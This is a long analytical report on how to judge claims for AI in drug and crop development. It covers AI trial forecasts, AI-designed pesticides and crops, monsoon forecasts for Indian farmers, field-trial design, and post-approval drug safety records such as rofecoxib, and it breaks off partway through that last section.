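| --- | --- | --- |
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Missed its goal |
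| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Success |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease (first trial) | Failure | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Failure |
| Litifilimab, for systemic lupus (two trials) | Failure of both | Both missed their goals |
| Zasocitinib, for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis (two trials) | Failure of both | Expected by the end of 2026 |

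The company gave its forecasts to a news agency in advance, which was good practice because it could not then quietly drop the wrong ones. BioinvestGPT got five of the first six right, but six forecasts are a small sample, and guessing by coin toss would get at least five right about 11% of the time. A better comparison is predicting failure every time, since most drugs fail. If Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure, that method would have got four of the first six right. After the lupus trials, the totals are seven of eight for the company and six of eight for always predicting failure.

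The lupus forecasts add little because lupus drugs are hard to develop. In BioSpace's *Biogen’s lupus bet offers mixed results*, analysts at the investment bank Stifel say systemic lupus has historically been "a very tough indication". A Biogen executive told Reuters before the results that algorithms trained on past lupus trials could be prone to predict failure. The del-desiran forecast is more impressive, because Novartis and its investors expected the drug to work. The company's shares fell 11% when it did not.

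The pelacarsen forecast was wrong. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle linked to heart disease, but it did not reduce heart attacks and strokes in the trial. Bragi Lovetrue, one of BioinvestGPT's founders, said afterwards that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model had ignored inherited differences in the particle's size. That may be correct, but the company found this explanation only after it knew the result. The explanation would be more convincing if the corrected model correctly predicted the results of other trials of drugs that lower lipoprotein(a).

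The error also shows a limit of using simulation as a check. Many researchers believed that lowering lipoprotein(a) would prevent heart attacks, and a simulation built on that assumption will predict the same result, which adds confidence but no independent evidence. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of chemical systems, told an audience in Shanghai that good models exist for atoms and proteins but not for patients. He still said he would not be surprised if Phase 3 results became predictable within five years.

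Plump, whose company owns zasocitinib, rejects the forecast that the drug will fail in bowel disease and doubts that AI can yet make definitive predictions. Both he and BioinvestGPT's developers have an interest in the outcome. The two trials will show whether the forecast is right, but they will not settle whether AI can make definitive predictions in general.

Francisco Beca, QuantHealth's chief medical officer, asks whether it is still ethical to put patients through a trial that will most likely fail. Patients in a failed trial bear risks and lose time, and a reliable forecast could prevent both. But when a company cancels a trial because of a forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was wrong. A model that wrongly rejected good drugs would keep its reputation, because those drugs would never be tested in patients. Companies could limit this problem by running a random sample of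 the trials the model predicts will fail, at least until it has a longer track record.

Even a correct forecast that a trial will fail may not justify abandoning the drug. AstraZeneca's lupus drug Saphnelo missed its goal in its first Phase 3 trial and later won approval. Litifilimab failed in systemic lupus but succeeded in a separate Phase 3 trial for the form that affects the skin.

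## Field trials and farm experiments in agriculture

Field trials serve roughly the same purpose for pesticides and crop varieties as clinical trials do for drugs. They cost much less, and a company can run them at dozens of sites. Yet outsiders know less about how AI-designed crop products perform than about AI-designed drugs, because companies rarely publish their field data. The best public evidence is on weather forecasts for farmers. Economists have tested these forecasts in randomised trials, and forecasters have checked their predictions against actual rainfall.

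### Designing a pesticide for many properties at once

A good pesticide kills the pest, spares the crop and other organisms, and costs little to make. It also has to last long enough to work and then break down. Chemists used to work on these requirements one at a time. According to AgWeb's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Rewrite the Crop Protection Playbook*, companies would find a promising molecule, improve its potency by working through thousands of similar molecules, and only then consider safety, cost and sustainability. Changing the molecule to fix a problem at that stage could undo earlier improvements.

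Syngenta's 50 or so models are meant to avoid this by working on all the properties together. In a typical system, a generator proposes a structure, each model predicts one property, and a formula combines the predictions into a single score. One common formula grades each property from 0 to 1 and multiplies the grades, so a molecule that does very badly on one property gets a low score even if it does well on the others. Syngenta can also draw on records of about half a million field trials dating back to the 1970s, which few competitors could match.

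A herbicide needs to persist long enough to control weeds but not so long that it harms the next crop. If half of it breaks down every 30 days, a quarter remains after 60 days, which may be enough to stop late weeds. About 6% remains after 120 days, when the farmer may want to sow a different crop. With a half-life of 60 days, 25% would remain after 120 days and could damage the new crop. The half-life also depends on the soil's temperature, moisture and microbes, so a prediction can be right for one farm and wrong for another.

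A molecule designed for 15 properties at once still needs to be tested for each one. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all 15 will be right for only about 21% of molecules.

Corteva, another large pesticide and seed company, uses AI to find both targets and molecules. Brian Lutz, a vice president there, told a US congressional subcommittee in 2025 that determining the structure of one protein used to take many months and often tens of thousands of dollars. A model now predicts it in seconds for a few pennies, according to AgFunderNews' *Corteva*. Lutz also said the company had modelled 10,000 molecules within weeks and found dozens of possible pesticides that its chemists could not have found otherwise. Nobody can check that last claim without comparing the results with those of a search done without AI. The molecules were also still being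 tested.

Corteva's example is also modest in scale. Duke, Twitty and colleagues (2024), in *New Approaches to Herbicide and Bioherbicide Discovery*, write that a major company physically screens 10,000 to 60,000 new molecules a year. Their review collects accounts by ten start-ups, one of which, Enko, searches far larger collections.

Enko starts with a library in which every molecule carries a DNA tag recording how chemists built it. The company mixes the library with a target protein and reads the tags of the molecules that bind. Machine learning helps pick out real binders from billions of readings. Chemists then remake those molecules without the tags and test whether they disable the protein. In one project, Enko screened more than 120 billion molecules against PPO, an enzyme that plants need to make chlorophyll. The screen included versions of the enzyme from weeds that resist existing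 herbicides, and it produced 15 chemical types to work from. A lead candidate reached the field about 18 months later.

### Why new modes of action are scarce

A pesticide's mode of action is the way it disables the pest, usually by blocking a particular protein. Farmers need new modes of action because pests that resist one chemical often resist others that work the same way. Companies once introduced a herbicide with a new mode of action about every three years, but the last major new mode of action dates from the 1980s. Duke and colleagues count only two since then, each used by a single herbicide, and one of those herbicides was not yet on sale in 2024.

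Part of the explanation is biological, because a suitable target has to be essential to the pest and either absent from crops, people and useful insects or different enough that a chemical can spare them. Duke and colleagues also describe diminishing returns from the traditional method of making compounds and spraying them on plants. Companies cut back their research while glyphosate controlled most weeds cheaply.

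An average new pesticide cost $302 million to bring to market in 2014–2019, including $127 million for discovery research. Even if AI made discovery free, a company would still have to spend $175 million on development, safety studies and registration.

Daniel Swale, an entomologist at the University of Florida, told the same congressional hearing that his group had developed effective insecticides against an insect that is devastating Florida's citrus trees. He thought they were unlikely to reach the market because of regulation and development costs, so his group has turned to AI to search for natural chemicals, which face much lighter registration requirements. This is a sensible response to the costs, but natural chemicals are not necessarily safe, and lighter requirements mean that reviewers see less evidence.

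Swale also pointed out that companies keep their discovery data private. Academic researchers therefore have little data to train models on, and outsiders have little to check a company's model against.

AI has not yet ended the shortage of herbicides with new modes of action. Penn State Extension's *What's New for Agronomic Weed Control* (2026) again listed no new modes of action among recent herbicides in the United States. In June 2026 the EPA registered two active ingredients new to American farmers, diflufenican and epyrifenacil, as CropWatch reports, but diflufenican's mode of action was already known. Bayer says it has over 15 new modes of action in development with help from its AI platform, according to Boursorama's *Bayer étoffe son portefeuille dans la protection des cultures*. But early projects often fail, so that count is a poor guide to how many will reach farmers.

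### Field results that companies report about themselves

Several products of these discovery platforms have reached field trials. Enko's PPO herbicide has the longest record, with about 200 trials in the United States over three years and activity against more than 40 weed species. The molecule is new, but it does not add a mode of action because existing herbicides already act on the same target.

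Enko has also tested herbicides against grass weeds in Britain and France, after trials in North America and Australia. AgNavigator's *Enko Chem reports breakthrough field trial success for next-generation graminicide portfolio* (2025) reports the company's claim that the herbicides outperformed existing products, but gives no figures.

Enko's most novel candidate is a cereal fungicide with a new mode of action, developed with Syngenta. The partners moved it into field trials based on tests in controlled environments, according to CropLife's *Enko and Syngenta Advance New, Novel Mode-of-Action Fungicide*. It has since completed a first year of trials in Europe, Asia and the Americas. In *Syngenta, Enko advance novel fungicide research after successful first-year trials* (Daily, 2026), Enko's chief executive, Anthony Klemm, said that disease control had held up in every region. The companies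 are keeping the data private because the product is still in development.

Another start-up, Moa Technology, finds herbicides by photographing tiny plants exposed to hundreds of thousands of compounds and using software to spot unfamiliar symptoms. This is automated screening more than AI design. Moa and its partner Nufarm report strong results over three seasons on several continents and are preparing to select a lead candidate. The Israeli company IBI Ag (2026) is at an earlier stage. It used AI to design insecticidal proteins from scratch and has tested them on insects, but has not yet run greenhouse or field trials.

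| Candidate | Field testing reported | Who reports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enko's PPO herbicide | About 200 US trials over three years | Enko, in Duke and colleagues' review |
| Enko's grass herbicides | Britain, France, North America, Australia | Enko |
| Enko and Syngenta's fungicide | One year in Europe, Asia and the Americas | Enko; Syngenta ran the trials |
| Moa and Nufarm's herbicide | Three seasons in Europe, Australia and the Americas | Both companies |
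| IBI Ag's insecticidal proteins | None yet | IBI Ag |

All of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in the product. Their statements also leave out the figures needed to judge the results, such as the percentage of weeds killed, the yield compared with untreated plots and the number of trials that went badly. Syngenta's decision to continue is some evidence that its fungicide works, because developing one that doesn't would waste the company's money. But that incentive applies mostly to efficacy, since a harm that appears on a neighbour's land costs the company little during a trial.

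None of the candidates in the table has reached registration. Klemm expects Enko's maize and soybean products to take another 5 to 10 years, depending on regulators, according to AgWeb's *Artificial Intelligence Joins The Fight Against Weeds, Insects And Disease*. Syngenta gives the same range for products that come entirely from its AI-based process.

### Choosing and editing crop varieties

In genomic selection, breeders choose seedlings by the yield that a model predicts from their DNA. They first grow several hundred or several thousand lines in field plots and record which version of each DNA marker every line carries. Markers are points at which plants of the same species differ. A model then estimates how much each marker adds to or subtracts from yield:

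predicted yield = average yield + sum of (copies of each marker × that marker's estimated effect)

Markers usually far outnumber lines, so the model has to shrink most estimated effects toward zero to avoid fitting noise.

The method is often worth using even when its predictions are mediocre, because it saves time. Breeders estimate progress with a version of the breeder's equation:

gain per year = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread / years per cycle

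Accuracy here is the correlation between the prediction and the plant's true genetic value. Suppose field testing has an accuracy of 0.8 and takes five years per cycle, while genomic selection has an accuracy of 0.5 and takes two years. If the other terms are equal, genomic selection makes progress about 56% faster. If its accuracy falls below 0.32, it is slower than field testing.

A model that predicts yield from genetic markers can lose accuracy for at least two reasons. Most markers predict yield only because they lie close to genes that affect it, and each generation of crossing separates some markers from those genes. A gene that raises yield in wet years may also lower it in dry ones, so a model trained on wet years will select the wrong plants for a drought. Breeders therefore have to keep growing some lines in the field to retrain the model. They also need to measure the traits they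 want to protect, since a model trained only on yield can select for plants that a new disease would destroy.

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA directly, and computational models can help choose which change to make. BioHeuris, a company founded in Argentina, uses this approach to make crops that survive herbicides. Its scientists use models to predict which changes to a protein would stop a herbicide from binding without disrupting the protein's normal function. They also make millions of random variants. They test the variants in microbes that carry the plant's gene and use the editing tool CRISPR to put the best changes into crops.

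One of the company's experiments shows why more tests must follow the microbe test. Its scientists made the same changes in the soybean, sorghum and cotton versions of one enzyme and found different degrees of resistance. Some changes helped in only certain crops. A model trained on soybean data could therefore be wrong about cotton, even though the two enzymes are closely related.

BioHeuris says it took herbicide-resistant sorghum and rice to field trials in three years and expects to reach farmers in six, at one-fiftieth of the cost of a genetically modified crop. Several countries, including the United States and Brazil, have confirmed that they do not class these plants as genetically modified, so they avoid a long regulatory process. Much of the projected saving presumably comes from avoiding that process, not from better predictions. Cultivated rice and sorghum can also cross with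 weedy relatives, which could then inherit the resistance, and a yield trial would not measure this.

### RNA pesticides and near-matches

RNA pesticides are designed to shut down a gene that the pest needs. Inside the insect's cells, active pieces of RNA about 21 letters long bind to messenger RNA with a matching sequence, and the cell stops making the corresponding protein. In principle, a designer can choose a sequence that occurs in the pest but not in bees.

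A piece of RNA can also act on sequences that match it imperfectly. Favaro (2026) explains in *Can AI help us design better and safer RNA-based pesticides?* that one insect has tens of thousands of messenger RNAs, averaging about 2,000 letters each, which gives thousands of possible unintended targets.

A rough calculation shows how quickly near-matches add up. With 20,000 messenger RNAs, there are about 40 million places where a 21-letter piece could bind. RNA has four letters, so there are 4²¹ possible sequences of that length, or about 4.4 trillion. If the sequences were random, the expected number of matches in a non-target insect would be:

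| Mismatched letters allowed | Expected matches for one piece |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.000009 |
| Up to 3 | 0.3 |
| Up to 4 | 5 |
| Up to 5 | 50 |

Manufacturers usually apply longer RNA, which the insect's cells cut up. A strand of 300 letters contains 280 overlapping pieces, so even with a limit of three mismatches there would be nearly 100 matches. Many of these would have no effect, because the position of a mismatch matters as well as the number. But real sequences are not random. Because insects share ancestors, a bee's version of an essential gene may closely resemble the pest's.

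It is therefore easy to check for exact matches but hard to predict which near-matches have an effect. Favaro is studying whether machine learning models can predict this after training on laboratory measurements of how RNA pieces interact with their targets. He says such models cannot yet fully replace laboratory tests, though they might reduce the number needed. The models also require the messenger RNA sequences of the species at risk, which are more likely to be available for honeybees than for most wild insects.

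Syngenta's EXORT, another RNA product, is closer to the market, but it is not a pesticide. It uses small RNAs that occur naturally in plants to adjust crop growth. Morrison (2026) reports in *Syngenta claims ‘first new mode of action in biologicals in 20 years’* that the company claims yield gains of 5–10% in trials in several countries and plans to launch EXORT in Latin America in 2027. These trials can help show whether small RNAs work outdoors, but not whether an insecticidal RNA would spare bees.

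### A field result with an effect size

For comparison, Duke and colleagues' review describes a field result from Kenya and includes the kind of numbers that the AI companies leave out. The product, developed without AI, is a fungus that kills striga, a parasitic weed that attaches to maize roots. Researchers selected strains that release amino acids toxic to striga but tolerable to maize. They supplied the strains to farmers on toothpicks, and the farmers grew more of the fungus on cooked rice and put a pinch in each planting hole.

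In 500 paired-plot trials over two seasons, the treatment raised yields by 42% to 56%. Each trial compared a treated plot with an untreated plot beside it, so both had the same weather and nearly the same soil. With 500 pairs, a few unusually good or bad fields could not produce a difference this large.

The result applies only to fields full of striga, where farmers had been losing 20% to 100% of their crop, because the fungus works by killing that weed. The developers have since replaced the toothpicks with a seed coating, which is cheaper and keeps longer. They report gains of 12 to 15 bags of maize per hectare with the coating, but these figures come from surveys of farmers, which are weaker evidence than paired plots. People who work for the company that sells the fungus wrote this part of the review, although the trial results had appeared in an earlier paper.

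### The monsoon forecast in Telangana

Advice is harder to test than a seed coating because it only works if farmers act on it. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a forecast of the monsoon's start in Telangana, a state in southern India. The researchers sampled about five farmers in each of 250 villages. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers in 100 villages received the forecast, farmers in another 100 received nothing, and farmers in the remaining 50 were offered insurance against a late monsoon.

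The Potsdam Institute for Climate Research issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. It predicted an average start to the monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early one and good news for those who had expected a late one. The researchers had asked every farmer beforehand when they expected the monsoon, so they could compare each group with similar farmers who had no forecast.

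| What farmers had expected | Change in land cultivated | Change in spending on the farm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An early monsoon | −22% | −9% (could be chance) |
| An average monsoon | −3% (could be chance) | −4% (could be chance) |
| A late monsoon | +21% (borderline) | +31% |

Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop. Across all three groups, food consumption per person rose by 7%. An index of overall welfare rose slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance).

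The effect on profits is unclear because floods hit many of the villages in July. When Burlig and colleagues left out flooded farms, profits moved in the expected directions, falling by about $341 among farmers who had cut back and rising by about $493 among those who had expanded. Both estimates are imprecise. Excluding flooded farms could also bias them, since farmers who had planted more land had more land exposed to flooding.

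The trial's results also depended partly on luck, because the forecast was exactly right that year. The trial therefore measures the value of a correct forecast. Tests on past data suggest that the system is right about 73% of the time, so farmers who rely on it for many years will sometimes get a wrong forecast. In the trial, farmers who had expected a late monsoon spent about $442 more than similar farmers without the forecast, and they could have lost much of that money if the rains had come late after all.

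The trial is sometimes cited as evidence for AI. A press account published by EPIC India, apparently about the same work, calls the forecast AI-based and reports net savings of up to $560 per farmer, citing a 2026 World Bank report. Burlig and colleagues do not describe the forecast as AI, and they call their savings estimate imprecise.

Other trials of weather information have had weaker results. Innovation Commission (2025) describes one in Colombia, where text messages with forecasts and prices seemed to cut labour costs by $103 per farmer, though the estimate was imprecise. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, farmers who received weather and market updates did not change their practices.

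### An AI forecast for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built and tested the system. Their approach is a useful model for other kinds of farm advice because, before anyone received a forecast, they set the benchmark it had to beat.

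Aitken and colleagues built a statistical model that uses past monsoon start dates and updates the odds as the season goes on, and they required any forecast to beat it. The average past start date would be too easy to beat, because a farmer can also see whether it has started raining. In one region, past dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June, but if it has not begun by then, the chance is 42%.

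The forecasts were scored partly with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 42%, a forecast of 42% has an expected score of 0.24, while the historical average of 9% has one of 0.35. A farmer could therefore score 31% better than the historical average just by noticing the lack of rain, and an AI model could show the same improvement without giving the farmer any new information.

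At longer lead times, the AI weather models alone did not meet the stricter standard for release. Forecasts from one of them, Google's NGCM, were overconfident, and even after correction they did worse than the simple statistical model on some measures. The researchers then combined NGCM, a European AI model and the statistical model, using weights that varied with lead time. The combined forecast beat the statistical model by about 15% on the Brier score one week ahead and remained slightly better at four weeks.

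The team tested the combined model on years left out of its training and on a separate period, 1965–1978, when its advantage was smaller and held only for forecasts up to three weeks ahead. The team also archived its 2025 forecasts publicly as it issued them. That year the monsoon stalled on its way north, and the forecasts scored about 20% better than the historical average. The developers did the scoring themselves, but others can repeat the calculation, so this is good evidence of accuracy.

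It is less certain whether the forecasts helped farmers. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that 31–52% of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans every year anyway. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised experiment in the state of Odisha, where farmers in 57 areas received voice calls and text messages, while those in 61 areas received only texts. Because both groups received the forecast, the experiment can measure the effect of adding calls but not the value of the forecast itself.

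Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions rather than by one season's yield or profit. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield. If the rain comes anyway, the farmer earns less than a neighbour who ignored the forecast, but the decision was still sound, just as insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire.

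The argument is convincing for a forecast that farmers understand and whose probabilities are known to be accurate. It does not apply to advice that nobody has checked, because a confident but wrong recommendation can change as many decisions as a good one.

### Testing an advice app

Apps that diagnose pests or recommend sprays have much less public evidence behind them than the monsoon forecast. Syngenta's descriptions of Cropwise Grower give the number of downloads and languages, but not how often its diagnoses or doses are right. Corteva is piloting a model to help American farmers decide when to spray maize against fungal disease, but its testimony to Congress described the idea without reporting results.

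In an independent test, outside agronomists would judge an app's answers to questions and photographs from new farms. The share of its disease alarms that are correct would depend heavily on how many of the plants are diseased. Suppose an app detects 95% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy plants. If half the plants in the test are diseased, 95% of its alarms are correct, but if only 2% of plants on real farms are diseased, that drops to 28%, and most farmers who spray on its advice are wasting money and chemicals. Farmers mostly photograph plants that already look ill, so the true share is probably between these two figures.

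Dose errors are rarer but can be more serious, and ruling them out takes a large test. By the rule of three, if a test of 300 recommendations finds no dangerous doses, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million users who each ask for one dose a year would receive 10,000 dangerous recommendations.

### What a field trial has to vary

A product that works in one field may fail in another because the soil, weather or number of pests differs. Morrison (2026), in *Generating more candidates can make the bottleneck worse*, describes this as a particular problem for biological products such as microbes, which perform unevenly across soils. The article's subject, the German company Soilytix, uses AI to narrow down candidates before the expensive field stage, to avoid adding to the backlog of untested ones.

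The number of plots matters less than how a company spreads them. If a trial covers S seasons, with L new sites each season and R pairs of plots at each site, the uncertainty in its average result is roughly:

variance = season variance / S + site variance / (S × L) + plot variance / (S × L × R)

Suppose the standard deviation of a treatment's effect on yield is 4 percentage points between seasons, 6 between sites and 10 between pairs of plots.

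| Design | Pairs of plots | Standard error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 season, 20 sites, 4 pairs per site | 80 | 4.4 |
| 1 season, 20 sites, 20 pairs per site | 400 | 4.2 |
| 4 seasons, 5 sites each, 4 pairs per site | 80 | 2.7 |

Using five times as many plots in one season barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 80 pairs over four seasons cuts it by more than a third. A true benefit of 6 points would usually be too small to distinguish from chance in either one-season design.

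Testing a product in more places can partly replace testing it over more years. A drought in Brazil does not affect fields in France, so one year of trials on several continents, as with the Enko and Syngenta fungicide, provides more evidence than one year in a single region. It still cannot show how the product performs on the same farm in good and bad years.

The trial also needs a range of pest pressure. A fungicide has no benefit in a summer without fungal disease, so companies often choose fields with a history of disease or deliberately infect the plants. This is an efficient way to test whether the product works, but the average farmer will gain less than the trial suggests because the average field has less disease.

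### A fertiliser plan tuned to one good season

Farm advice based on a single season can be wrong even if the data are perfect. In an example with assumed figures, each kilogram of nitrogen fertiliser adds 25 kilograms of maize per hectare until lack of water stops further growth. In a good season the limit is 180 kilograms of nitrogen, which raises the yield from 3,500 to 8,000 kilograms. In a dry season it is 80 kilograms, which raises the yield from 2,500 to 4,500. Maize sells for $0.20 a kilogram, nitrogen costs $1.20 a kilogram, and the farm's other costs are $750 per hectare.

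A model trained on the good season recommends 180 kilograms at sowing. A more cautious plan is to apply 80 kilograms at sowing and another 100 later if the rains are good. The extra trip across the field costs $15.

| Plan | Profit per hectare, good season | Profit per hectare, dry season | Average if 3 seasons in 10 are dry | Nitrogen unused in a dry season |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 kg at sowing | $634 | −$66 | $424 | 100 kg |
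| 80 kg at sowing | $254 | $54 | $194 | None |
| 80 kg at sowing, 100 kg later if it rains | $619 | $54 | $450 | None |

In a trial run in a good season, the first plan would come out $15 ahead of the third. Over many seasons, the third plan earns about $26 more per year on average and avoids the loss in dry years. Adding more plots in the good season would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

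The first plan still earns far more on average than a flat 80 kilograms, because too little fertiliser in a good year costs more than too much in a dry one. Farmers without the time or equipment for a second application therefore have a good reason to apply the larger amount, and a model that maximises their profit will recommend it. The remaining harm falls on other people. If half of the unused nitrogen washes out of the soil the next winter in 200 millimetres of drainage, the water will contain about 25 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per litre, compared with the US drinking water limit of 10.

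### Effects outside the plot

The nitrate example is typical of the harms that field trials miss. The water may take years to reach a well, and the well may belong to someone else. Researchers can measure drainage below a plot if they install the equipment, but they don't need it for a trial designed to measure yield.

Small field trials can underestimate pollinators' exposure to a product. Honeybees collect food over several kilometres, so a hive near a small treated plot gets most of its nectar from untreated land. Its exposure could be many times higher once every farm in the district uses the product. Small trials were poorly suited to showing how widespread use of neonicotinoid insecticides would affect bees.

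Price changes can also affect neighbouring farms. In Telangana, the forecast led some farmers to plant more cash crops, but a few hundred farmers are too few to change market prices. If millions respond to the same forecast, the extra harvest may lower the price for everyone growing those crops, including farmers who never received the forecast. Burlig and colleagues checked whether the forecast spread to other farmers in the same villages and found no evidence that it had, but they note that this does not rule out effects through prices.

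Resistance depends on scale more than any of these do. Suppose that 1 weed in 10 million carries a mutation that protects it from a new herbicide, and that there are 100 weeds per square metre. If each of 200 trials treats 100 square metres, the trials expose 2 million weeds, and the chance that at least one is resistant is about 18%. Researchers would probably assume the sprayer had missed a lone survivor. On a million hectares of farmland, the same herbicide would be applied to a trillion weeds, of which 100,000 would be resistant and could reproduce.

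Some developers hope to avoid this with herbicides that a weed could survive only if it had two mutations at once. In an example given by Projini, another company in Duke and colleagues' review, the two mutations occur in 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million plants, so both would occur together in 1 in 10 trillion. On the same million hectares, there would be only about a 10% chance of finding a single resistant weed at the start. This assumes that the weed has no other way to survive. Some weeds break a herbicide down before it reaches its target, and one such mechanism can protect them however many targets the herbicide has. Glyphosate was already used on a vast area when resistant weeds became a serious problem for farmers.

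## Harms found only after approval

By early December 2026, no drug widely accepted as AI-designed had regulatory approval, so no post-market record exists for one. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November, lists none with full FDA approval. Zasocitinib could be the first, though whether it counts as AI-designed is disputed. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the decision in mid-March 2027. Baricitinib has been on sale for years, but AI only suggested a new use for it. For now, the evidence on harms found after approval comes from conventionally developed products.

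### How often new drugs turn out to have further risks

Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, 2017). They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The delay is unsurprising, because most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to the group's earlier work, as described in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*.

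Three other studies give different figures, partly because they count different things. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for a longer period. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on surrogate endpoints, and also counts ordinary label warnings. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases.

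| Study | Drugs | Share affected | Time to first event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved in 2001–2010 | 32.0% | Median 4.2 years |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 approved in 2001–2019 | 23.2% | Median 1.8 to 3.1 years, among drugs with an action in the first five years |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 69.2% | Median 2.2 years |
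| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | Rare-disease drugs, 1999–2018 | 14.5% with a severe event | Average 4.0 years |

The figure for cancer drugs is high mostly because it includes ordinary label warnings. Excluding these leaves a total of 12 boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, so at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event of the kind Downing and colleagues counted.

Most of these drugs stayed on the market. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* gives a withdrawal rate of 1.4% for the 560 drugs. *How safe are new drugs?* reports a higher rate in Canada, where companies or regulators withdrew 4.2% of the drugs approved from 1990 to 2009. A regulator can also decide that a serious harm is worth accepting. The leukaemia drug Iclusig left the US market in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots and returned two months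 later, since its few patients had so much to gain from it.

Withdrawing a harmful drug usually takes years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers withdrawals worldwide. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of the harm and 10 years to the first withdrawal. The delays seem to be shorter for newer drugs, partly because the data on recent launches can include only quick withdrawals. For example, a drug launched in 2005 and withdrawn in 2030 can't appear in any study yet.

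### Four timelines

Four well-known cases show what happens during these delays. One is a painkiller and three are farm chemicals.

| Product and harm | First use | First signal | Confirmation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rofecoxib: heart attacks and strokes | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | New label in 2002, withdrawal in 2004 |
| Neonicotinoids: damage to bees | Early 1990s | Mid-1990s | 2012–2015 | French suspension on sunflowers in 1999, EU restrictions in 2013, EU outdoor ban in 2018 |
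| Glyphosate: resistant weeds | 1974 | 1996 | 2000–2005 in the United States | Other herbicides and new crops; no withdrawal |
| Diflufenican: trifluoroacetic acid in groundwater | 1980s in Europe | About 2020 in Denmark | Contamination confirmed, harm to people not | Danish ban in 2025, US approval in 2026 |

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It treated pain and caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the US Senate after the drug's withdrawal that about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials before approval, without any increase in heart attacks or strokes. But the trials had included few people with heart disease. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* reports that 68.8% of older arthritis patients in Western Australia were also taking medicines for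 heart or circulatory disease in 2000.

The first signal came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran to confirm the benefit to the stomach. It compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. However, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, or about 20 heart attacks against 4. If the drugs were equally risky, a split at least this unfavourable to rofecoxib would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

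Chance could not reasonably explain the gap in heart attacks, so the argument was about its cause. The trial's researchers suggested that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But VIGOR had no placebo group, because those patients would have gone without pain relief, so it could not rule this explanation out.

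Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000. The agency approved a label describing the risk 22 months later, in April 2002. The risk was not confirmed until September 2004, during a trial of about 2,600 patients that was testing whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the colon. A safety board stopped the trial because patients on the drug were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib within days, and FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) states that the agency had not required the withdrawal.

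Missing data made the misreading easier. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that added unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports and found a statistically significant increase in serious clots. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes another Merck trial, whose published report left out some patients' deaths. The report's first author said Merck had written the initial paper and sent it to him for editing.

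A delay before the harm appears is a less certain explanation. Kweder said the difference from placebo began at 18 months, which would be after most trials end. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, found an increased risk in British patients after only three months of continuous use. The 18 months may therefore partly reflect how long a trial of that size needs to record enough heart attacks to show a difference.

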